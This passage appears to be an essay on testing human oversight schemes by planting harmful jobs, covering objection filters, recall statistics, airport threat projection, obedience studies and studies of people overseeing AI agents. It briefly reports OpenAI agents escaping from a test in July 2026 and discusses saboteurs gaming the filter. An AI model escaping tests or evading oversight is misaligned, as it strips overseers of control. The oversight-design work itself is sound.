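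The researchers deny giving confidential information to outsiders. In a post reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak writes that OpenAI told him it fired him over how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. He adds that "talking to METR was my job". Balesni says he had permission to discuss a safety proposal with an outside researcher and first removed company secrets from it. Wang says OpenAI cited her repeated access to an executive's email. She had asked the company to remove that access nearly a year earlier, and says she immediately reported opening a sensitive message by mistake. OpenAI's spokeswoman said the access itself was not the problem. In their letter in Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*, the three say they acted "within the working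 norms of the time".

The public evidence doesn't settle the dispute. OpenAI hasn't said what information it believes the researchers mishandled, and it may have good reasons to keep that private. If the researchers are right, the company dismissed them for work it had assigned. If OpenAI is right, they went outside the approved channels, and a company can't let each employee decide which secrets to share. In either case, colleagues who are unsure what they may share will probably hold back even information they're allowed to share. Korbak says some are now afraid to talk to outside organisations.

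Clearer rules would have helped both sides. In their letter, quoted by thezvi in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, the researchers ask OpenAI to set out how employees may work with such organisations. Anthropic set a rule of this kind in October 2026, when it announced that its staff should share information with METR except in certain categories, such as model architectures. An independent adjudicator could also have examined OpenAI's confidential evidence and given both sides written reasons without making that evidence public.

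### Rules for the sorting stage

No filter should be able to close an objection for good. The designer should keep every dismissed objection, along with the version of the filter that dismissed it, so that an independent person can reopen the case. When a job could do irreversible harm, that person has to review the dismissal before the job resumes. If 5% of the 865 dismissed flags concern such jobs, reading those would take about 43 hours a week, which is roughly the work of one more full-time reader.

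Participants who object to the instructions, the designer or the filter itself should be able to bypass the filter and write directly to the independent adjudicator. Saboteurs could misuse this route, so the designer might give each participant one direct objection a week and restore it whenever the adjudicator finds the concern reasonable. With 100 reviewers, this adds at most about 100 hours of reading, plus the time needed for any restored objections.

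The objector should also receive a notice giving the result, the reason for it, whether a person or an AI system made the decision, and how to appeal. A numbered receipt like NASA's would let her look up the ruling without revealing her name to the designer. Detailed reasons can teach a saboteur how to get false objections through, so the notice shouldn't include the filter's score or its exact criteria.

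Finally, the adjudicator should publish how often objections succeed. In the running example, even a perfect adjudicator would uphold objections to only 1.1% of flagged jobs, and that low rate could discourage participants who don't know how rare harm is. The adjudicator should therefore explain the figure and publish separate rates for the jobs that people read, for appeals and for the random sample of dismissals. The rate for sampled dismissals is the best guide to the filter's quality. It would average about 0.26% for the filter in the example, compared with 1.1% for a filter that dismissed flags at random.

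## Planting harmful tasks to test whether objections survive

The rates in the running example are invented. In a real scheme, nobody knows beforehand how many harmful jobs participants will object to, or how many of those objections will survive the filter and the adjudicator. Random checks measure these rates slowly because real harms are rare. A designer can measure them much faster by planting jobs known to be harmful and tracking what happens to them. These are seeded tasks, like the known-answer questions that score individual participants, but each is a whole job and the results describe the whole scheme.

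### How to plant a harmful job

Suppose the designer wants to know whether anyone would stop the hospital's software from deleting the log of who opened patients' files. The test has seven steps:

1. Choose the harms. Past incidents are a good start, but an independent person should choose some of them, because the designer can't plant a harm she doesn't recognise. Some of the harms should come from the instructions themselves.
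2. Write a harmless twin for each harmful job. The twin is identical except for the fact that makes the original harmful. In this case, the twin's code copies the log to a secure archive before deleting it.
3. Split both jobs exactly as the scheme splits real ones. If the whole harm appears on one screen when a real one would be spread over three, the test is too easy.
4. Plant the jobs unannounced, a few at a time, in the normal queue and at normal pay. No participant should get both twins, and nobody who handles objections should know which jobs are planted.
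5. Block any real effect. The files should contain invented patients, and the code must be unable to run even if everybody approves it.
6. Follow each job through every stage. Record who saw which fragments, who objected, what the filter did, how the adjudicator ruled and whether the job actually stopped.
7. Debrief the participants.

Altering a real job is usually better than inventing one, because an invented job may differ from real work in ways its author doesn't notice. The job's client should agree to the change, since participants may come to believe that the client did something terrible.

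Marking a job as a test does not make it safe, as OpenAI's agents showed when they escaped from a test in July 2026. The designer should therefore remove passwords and network access from planted jobs.

Somebody outside the scheme should keep a sealed list of the planted tasks. If a participant is alarmed enough to call the hospital or the police, the keeper of the list can immediately confirm that no patient is in danger. The list also stops the designer from quietly dropping embarrassing results.

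Participants would spend 150 hours on the test if it had 300 harmful jobs and 300 twins, with five three-minute reviews per job. Writing the jobs would take much longer, 150 working days for one person at half a day per pair.

### What 300 planted jobs can show

Suppose the designer plants 300 pairs in the running example and gets these results.

| Stage | Harmful jobs remaining | Share that survived this stage | Harmless twins remaining |
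|---|---|---|---|
| Planted | 300 | – | 300 |
| At least one participant objects | 167 | 56% | 45 |
| The filter passes the objection to a person | 133 | 80% | 6 |
| The adjudicator upholds it | 100 | 75% | 1 |

The scheme stopped 100 of the 300 harmful jobs, so its estimated recall is 33%. Another 300 jobs would give a slightly different figure. The usual measure of this uncertainty is the standard error, the square root of *r*(1 − *r*) / *n*, where *r* is the estimated recall and *n* is the number of plants. Here it is 2.7 percentage points. The 95% interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, or about 28% to 39%. If the plants resemble real harmful jobs, the scheme stops between five and eight of the 20 each week.

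Halving the width of the interval would take four times as many planted tasks. With a second round of 300, recall would have to fall by about eight points before the designer could be confident that the drop wasn't due to chance.

The calculation also treats the 300 jobs as independent. If they are 30 ideas with ten variations each, people who miss one variation will tend to miss the others. With a correlation of 0.3 between variations, the 300 jobs provide about as much information as 81 independent ones, and the interval widens to between 23% and 44%.

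To find the weakest stage, the designer can count the harmful jobs lost at each. Participants failed to object to 133, the filter dismissed objections to 34, and the adjudicator rejected 33. Because more jobs reach the early stages, counts alone can mislead, so the designer should also compare the share that survives each stage. Here the participants are the weakest stage by both measures. If every harmful job drew an objection and the later stages worked as before, the scheme would stop about 180 of the 300. A perfect filter would stop only about 126 if the other stages were unchanged, and a perfect adjudicator 133. The estimate of 180 is probably too high, because harms that nobody noticed may also be harder for the filter and the adjudicator to recognise.

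The difference between the filter's 80% and the adjudicator's 75% could easily be due to chance, because so few jobs reached these stages.

The designer still has to find out why 133 jobs drew no objection. Some participants may have seen nothing wrong, and others may have noticed the harm and stayed silent. More context might help the first group, while the second may need better protection from retaliation. Before revealing that a recent job was planted, the designer can ask participants whether anything about it bothered them. The designer can ask the same question about ordinary jobs so that being asked doesn't reveal which jobs were planted.

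### Why the twins matter

A participant who objected to everything would catch every planted harm. Sterchi, Hättenschwiler and Schwaninger (2019), in *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage*, explain that the share of targets someone finds must therefore be read alongside the share of harmless items they reject. If participants had objected to 150 of the 300 harmless twins instead of 45, they would mostly have been reacting to the mention of an access log, and only slightly to the harm.

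The measure *d′* is a common way to separate a reviewer's ability to recognise harm from their willingness to object. It converts the reviewer's rates of objecting to harmful and harmless jobs to positions on a standard bell curve, then subtracts the second from the first. A reviewer who objects to 15% of harmful jobs and 2% of harmless ones has a *d′* of 1.02. If a reminder to be careful raises these rates to 30% and 6%, *d′* becomes 1.03, which suggests that the reminder made the reviewer more willing to object but no better at recognising harm.

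That conclusion could be wrong. When Sterchi and colleagues told 31 airport screeners to reject bags more readily, *d′* fell even though the screeners' underlying ability seemed unchanged. If reviewers behave the same way, their ability could improve after the reminder while *d′* stays the same. Sterchi and colleagues recommend calculating a related measure as well, one that allows for targets of varying difficulty.

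### When the test finds no misses

Suppose the scheme stops all 30 planted jobs that send data outside the organisation. Its true miss rate for such jobs could still be well above zero. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no misses in *n* plants is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest miss rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result:

1. (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05
2. *n* × log(1 − *p*) = log(0.05), which is about −3
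3. For small *p*, log(1 − *p*) is about −*p*, so *p* is about 3 / *n*.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. With 30 plants and no misses, the miss rate could be as high as about 10%. With 300 plants and no misses, it could be as high as about 1%, which would let through about ten harmful jobs a year in the running example. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% would take 3,000 plants with no misses.

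By the same rule, if the scheme stops none of 30 planted tasks of some type, it probably stops fewer than 10% of real tasks of that type.

### Testing with a pretend saboteur

The designer can also use plants to test the scheme against sabotage, by asking some participants to play saboteurs who approve every planted job they review. If a pretend saboteur replaces one of the five reviewers in the running example, the share of harmful jobs that draw an objection should fall from 56% to 48%. A much larger drop would suggest that the saboteur is influencing the others, perhaps by talking to them. Other pretend saboteurs could flood the filter with false objections while the designer checks whether the planted warnings still get through.

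### Threat images in airport baggage

Airports have used planted threats for years. A screener clears or rejects a bag from its X-ray image, often within about six seconds, according to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* (Donnelly, Muhl-Richardson and colleagues, 2019). Rejection usually leads to a hand search, much as an objection leads to a check. Because real bombs and guns are rare, many airports use threat image projection, which adds a recorded image of a weapon to the X-ray of a real passenger's bag. Screeners get feedback on whether they found it. At many European airports, those who find too few must retrain and pass a test before returning to work.

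The method works as intended only if the weapons look real. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) had 51 professional screeners rate 600 such images from their own airport, with at least 12 screeners rating each image. The screeners judged that 14% of the images looked artificial overall. When asked about specific faults, they found visible artefacts in 24%, such as a weapon that seemed to pass through the heel of a shoe, and an unrealistic scenario in 26%, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse where nobody would hide it. They found at least one of these two problems in 34% of the images.

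Screeners at the airport found 88% of the projected threats. Riz à Porta and colleagues think this overstates how many real threats the screeners would find, because unrealistic images are generally easier to spot. They still consider the method useful for comparing screeners, since those who do better on projected threats also do better on a separate certification test.

Most of the unrealistic images showed weapons among loose items in a tray. Of the tray images, 65% had an artefact or an unrealistic scenario, compared with 8% of the images that showed a weapon inside a bag. The bag images tended to look more realistic when they had more clutter and overlapping objects. A designer could similarly plant harms in complicated jobs, where an alteration is less obvious. But some should go into simple jobs too, or participants may stop looking for harm there.

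Riz à Porta and colleagues also describe checking the images in advance by preparing a complete picture of a bag with its weapon. This works only where screeners can't see that the real bag is different. In decomposed oversight, participants see only what is on the screen, so an independent person can check every planted job for inconsistencies before anyone reviews it.

### Why people miss rare harms

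Planting harmful tasks makes harm more common, which can change how well people find it. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) describes a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues in which people did an artificial baggage-screening task. When the share of images containing a target fell from 50% to 1%, the share of targets people missed quadrupled. Later studies also found the effect in trained radiologists and airport screeners.

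One explanation is that people who rarely find a target demand stronger evidence before reporting one and give up searching sooner. Slowing them down doesn't reliably help when the search is difficult. A second searcher may not help much either, because people tend to miss the same targets.

*Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) also found that people who label images for AI systems were more likely to miss targets when targets were rarer. Combining several people's answers reduced misses in most conditions, but not when only 10% of the images contained a target. In one version of that condition, individuals already missed more than half of the targets, so combining their answers couldn't be expected to help.

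Only 0.2% of jobs in the running example are harmful, so a test in which half the jobs are harmful would be badly misleading. If reviewers missed 20% of harms in such a test and the fourfold increase applied to them, they would miss 80% when only 1% of jobs were harmful. Planting all 300 harmful jobs in one week would raise the harmful share from 0.2% to 3%. Spreading them over 30 weeks would raise it only to 0.3%, but if the scheme changed during those months, the result would be an average across the old and new versions.

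### Planted cases against double review

If people miss harms because they are rare, a designer might permanently plant many of them to keep people alert. Chen and Howe tested this idea with simulated breast screening. They compared it with the practice of a screening service in Victoria, Australia, where two radiologists read each scan and a third settles any disagreement.

In the experiments, 4% of the real images contained a target. Under double review, two people searched each image. Under the alternative, only one person searched each real image, and searchers used the time saved to search planted images, all of which contained a target. This raised the overall share of images with targets to 44%. Participants got feedback on the planted images but not on the real ones. Additional reviewers then checked what the searchers had reported.

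In the first experiment, people looked for a faint letter T on a noisy background. Those who saw planted images found more of the real targets but probably also raised more false alarms. There was weak evidence that they had become better at telling targets from the background. The second experiment used fuzzy discs that looked more like tumours. Planting again seemed to increase the number of targets found, but it almost tripled the false alarm rate, to about 20%, and there was no sign that people had become better at telling targets from the background. Chen and Howe concluded that they couldn't recommend a clinical trial.

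Most participants were students, so trained radiologists might respond differently. The participants also knew about the planted images, because Chen and Howe thought it would be impossible to deceive professionals in a real clinic. The experiments compared two ways of finding more targets, so they aren't evidence against planting a few cases to measure how well a scheme works.

For decomposed oversight, the increase in false alarms could create a lot of extra work. If constant planting raised the false objection rate in the running example from 2% to 6%, the number of harmless jobs with at least one objection would rise from 959 to about 2,660 a week. That may be acceptable if the harms are severe and objections take little work to check, but a designer could get a similar result by asking participants to object more readily.

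Shorter bursts of frequent targets are another option. In another experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, people searched 1,000 X-ray images of luggage in which targets were rare. The search was interrupted by ten blocks of 40 images, in which half the images contained targets and people got feedback. People then missed targets in the other images no more often than in the blocks, although they raised more false alarms. Two later studies, of airport screeners and of laboratory staff who look for cervical cancer, found that bursts also improved people's ability to tell targets from harmless items. But the benefit fades within a few dozen images. A designer who uses bursts for training should keep them apart from the planted jobs that measure recall, or the measurement will reflect participants at their most alert.

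### Nurses and a dangerous order

Unlike a screener who finds a weapon in a bag, someone who objects to harmful work may have to defy an instruction. The best-known planted test of this took place in a hospital. Simply Psychology's *Hofling Hospital Experiment (1966)* describes how a researcher working with the psychiatrist Charles Hofling telephoned 22 nurses on night duty. He introduced himself as a doctor they had never met and told them to give a patient 20 milligrams of a drug called Astroten, twice the maximum daily dose on its label. The drug wasn't on the ward's stock list, and hospital rules forbade nurses to take such orders by telephone.

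Of the 22 nurses, 21 began to comply. A hidden observer stopped each of them before the patient received the pills, which contained only sugar. When researchers described the same situation to 33 other nurses and student nurses, 31 said they would refuse. The comparison is rough because the second group was mostly students and faced no pressure, but it is a good reason not to rely on participants' predictions about whether they would object.

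Interviews with the nurses who complied suggest two different failures. About half hadn't noticed that the dose was too high. The rest had noticed but assumed that a doctor's dose must be safe. They also said that doctors often gave orders by telephone and became annoyed if anyone refused.

In 1977, Steven Rank and Cardell Jacobson reported a version closer to everyday practice. Their caller used a real doctor's name, and the nurses knew the drug, Valium, and could consult colleagues. Only 2 of 18 nurses prepared to give the overdose. The samples are small, but chance is unlikely to explain such a large difference. The 95% interval for compliance is about 77% to nearly 100% in Hofling's test and about 1% to 35% in Rank and Jacobson's.

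The contrast suggests that people are more likely to refuse a harmful instruction when they understand the work and have someone to ask. Many participants in decomposed oversight resemble Hofling's nurses because they work alone on unfamiliar material, for a client they can't identify, and take instructions from someone who seems to know more.

Research on Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, in which an experimenter told people to give someone what they believed were increasingly strong electric shocks, offers some support. *The Milgram Paradigm After 35 Years* (Blass, 1999) describes a man who stopped at 255 volts although the experimenter assured him the shocks caused no permanent tissue damage. He was an electrical engineer who had received shocks himself, so he could rely on his own expertise rather than the experimenter's. *Meta-Milgram* (Haslam, Loughnan and Perry, 2014) combined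 data from 740 participants across 21 versions of the experiment and found that 43.6% obeyed to the end. Group pressure to disobey was one of eight factors that influenced the obedience rate.

Rank and Jacobson changed the doctor, the drug and the access to colleagues at once, so their result can't show which change mattered. JoVE, a publisher of science videos, credits the chance to discuss the decision, but familiarity with Valium could explain the result just as well. Access to colleagues doesn't always stop people from following a bad order. Simply Psychology describes a 2020 simulation in which a senior doctor gave 48 emergency teams an incorrect drug order, and half the teams followed it even though their members could talk to each other.

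Nursing has also changed since the 1960s, when doctors had more power over nurses and hospitals had fewer automatic checks. But a recent experiment still found high obedience. In *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner* (Grzyb and Dolinski, 2025), participants checked another person's answers and punished mistakes with what they thought were shocks. Of the 40 who did this without first teaching the other person, 36 continued to the last switch, marked 150 volts. Grzyb and Dolinski expected teaching first to reduce obedience, and their results partly confirmed this.

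Planted jobs can be used to test separately the factors that Rank and Jacobson changed together. The designer could attach a statement of purpose to a random half of the 300 harmful jobs and, independently, let reviewers consult a colleague on a random half. Each comparison would be between two groups of 150 jobs. It would have about an 80% chance of detecting a 16-point difference in the share of jobs that draw an objection, but could easily miss a smaller one.

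### Recent tests of people who oversee AI

In several recent experiments, researchers hid problems in an AI system's work and recorded whether people found them. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people oversaw AI agents whose work sometimes contained silent defects, which cause no visible failure. The participants ran tests and inspected outputs, but they never produced the one piece of evidence that would have exposed the defect, and they sometimes misread the evidence they had. They were about equally confident on every task, even though they found far more defects on some tasks than on others. Designers therefore can't replace planted tasks with a survey asking participants how thoroughly they checked.

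*Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) studied websites with manipulative designs. Participants watched recordings of Operator, an AI agent that uses websites on a person's behalf, completing tasks on sample sites. The researchers didn't tell participants the study was about manipulation, so that they would behave naturally. Recordings are a safe way to plant a harm because the agent can't do anything new, but for the same reason, they can't show whether a person would have stopped the agent in time.

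These experiments test whether people notice defects or manipulation, not whether they would refuse work they considered wrong. They are also fairly typical of the field. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) points out that most experiments on human oversight use artificial checking tasks in controlled settings, and that researchers are only beginning to study how people oversee AI in their actual work. Planting harmful jobs in a working scheme would help fill this gap by tracing a warning from the participant who raises it to the person who can stop the job.

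### How the test can mislead

Participants may recognise the plants, as screeners sometimes do. For example, every planted job might have a slightly newer date or come from the same client. The designer can check for this after the test by showing participants a mix of planted and real harmful jobs and asking them to tell the two apart. If they are right much more than half the time, the measured recall is probably too high. A filter can learn to recognise plants too, so the designer shouldn't train it on jobs from earlier tests.

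The planted harms may also be too obvious, because the harms that come to mind easily may be easy to spot. Suppose half of the 300 plants are obvious, and the scheme stops 75 of those 150 but only 25 of the 150 subtle ones. If nine in ten real harms are subtle, its recall on real jobs is about 20%, well below the interval of 28% to 39% measured on the plants. The designer should report results separately for each level of difficulty, and have independent people rate the difficulty before the test. Real harms found in random checks can show which mixture is realistic, though slowly.

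Participants who know that some jobs are planted may assume that every harm is a test. Some will then object more readily, because accusing an imaginary client has no consequences. Others may not bother to report a real harm, or may even comply to be helpful. In *A novel experimental approach to study disobedience to authority*, researchers asked people why they had obeyed orders to give someone painful shocks, and the wish to help science came up 31 out of 70 times. One person wanted to avoid biasing the study. It is therefore hard to predict whether planted tasks will overstate or understate people's willingness to object.

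Keeping plants rare reduces this problem. If the designer plants ten harmful jobs a week alongside the 20 real ones, a harmful job is twice as likely to be real as planted. If the designer planted all 300 in a single week, about 94% of harmful jobs would be fake, and participants would usually be right to assume that a harm was a test. The designer can tell participants the true ratio and ask them to treat every harm as real.

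Planted harms can't reveal a mistake shared by everyone who designs the test. If neither the designer nor the independent author thinks deleting the access log is harmful, neither will plant it. They might use it as a harmless twin and count a correct objection as a false alarm. Someone should therefore read a participant's reasons for objecting to a twin before recording the objection as an error.

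### Deceiving and distressing participants

Planted tasks deceive people and will upset some of them. The nurses in Hofling's study hadn't agreed to take part and couldn't withdraw. They later reported embarrassment, mild anxiety and guilt, according to JoVE. Researchers interviewed each nurse within about half an hour, but according to Simply Psychology, the interviews can't fully undo the harm, and a modern ethics committee would approve such a study only under strict conditions.

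A designer can avoid some of the deception by asking for consent before work starts. Participants can be told that a few jobs are tests, some involving apparent harm, and that they won't know which ones at the time. They should be able to decline planted jobs without losing ordinary work. Advance notice makes people more suspicious of everything they see, and those who decline may differ from those who agree, but without consent the designer would be experimenting on workers who had no choice.

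Consent doesn't prevent distress, because people can't always predict what will upset them. *Worker Discretion Advised* (2025) interviewed crowd workers who handle harmful content for AI companies. One saw a violent fight in a task and only then realised that they never wanted to see people getting injured. Others may play down their discomfort because they need the money. The safest approach is to plant harms that are serious without being graphic. For example, a leaked list of diagnoses tests whether people will object to a breach of privacy.

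*Activating the Annotator* (2026) describes a more careful study. Participants labelled posts that might be hateful and answered questions about their own experiences, and several disclosed discrimination or insecure immigration status. They knew about the offensive content beforehand and could leave at any time. The researchers also limited the length of the conversations, added a closing exchange to help people wind down, and didn't press anyone who gave short answers on sensitive subjects. The researchers recommend treating emotional labour as a burden on workers. For planted jobs, this means paying people for the time they spend objecting, being debriefed and recovering.

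Participants who are debriefed immediately may tell others and spoil the rest of a 30-week test, but those who have to wait may spend months believing that a hospital covered up snooping. The designer can truthfully tell an objector right away that the job has stopped and that no patient was affected, then explain the test later. Anyone who is still distressed should hear the full explanation immediately, even if the designer then has to discard some of the remaining planted tasks.

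People who approved a planted harm also need care, because they may feel as guilty as the nurses did. The designer can publish results for the whole group and let each person choose whether to hear their own. These results shouldn't affect anyone's pay or job. Otherwise participants would have a reason to object to anything that looked like a test, and the designer would be punishing people for a harm she invented.
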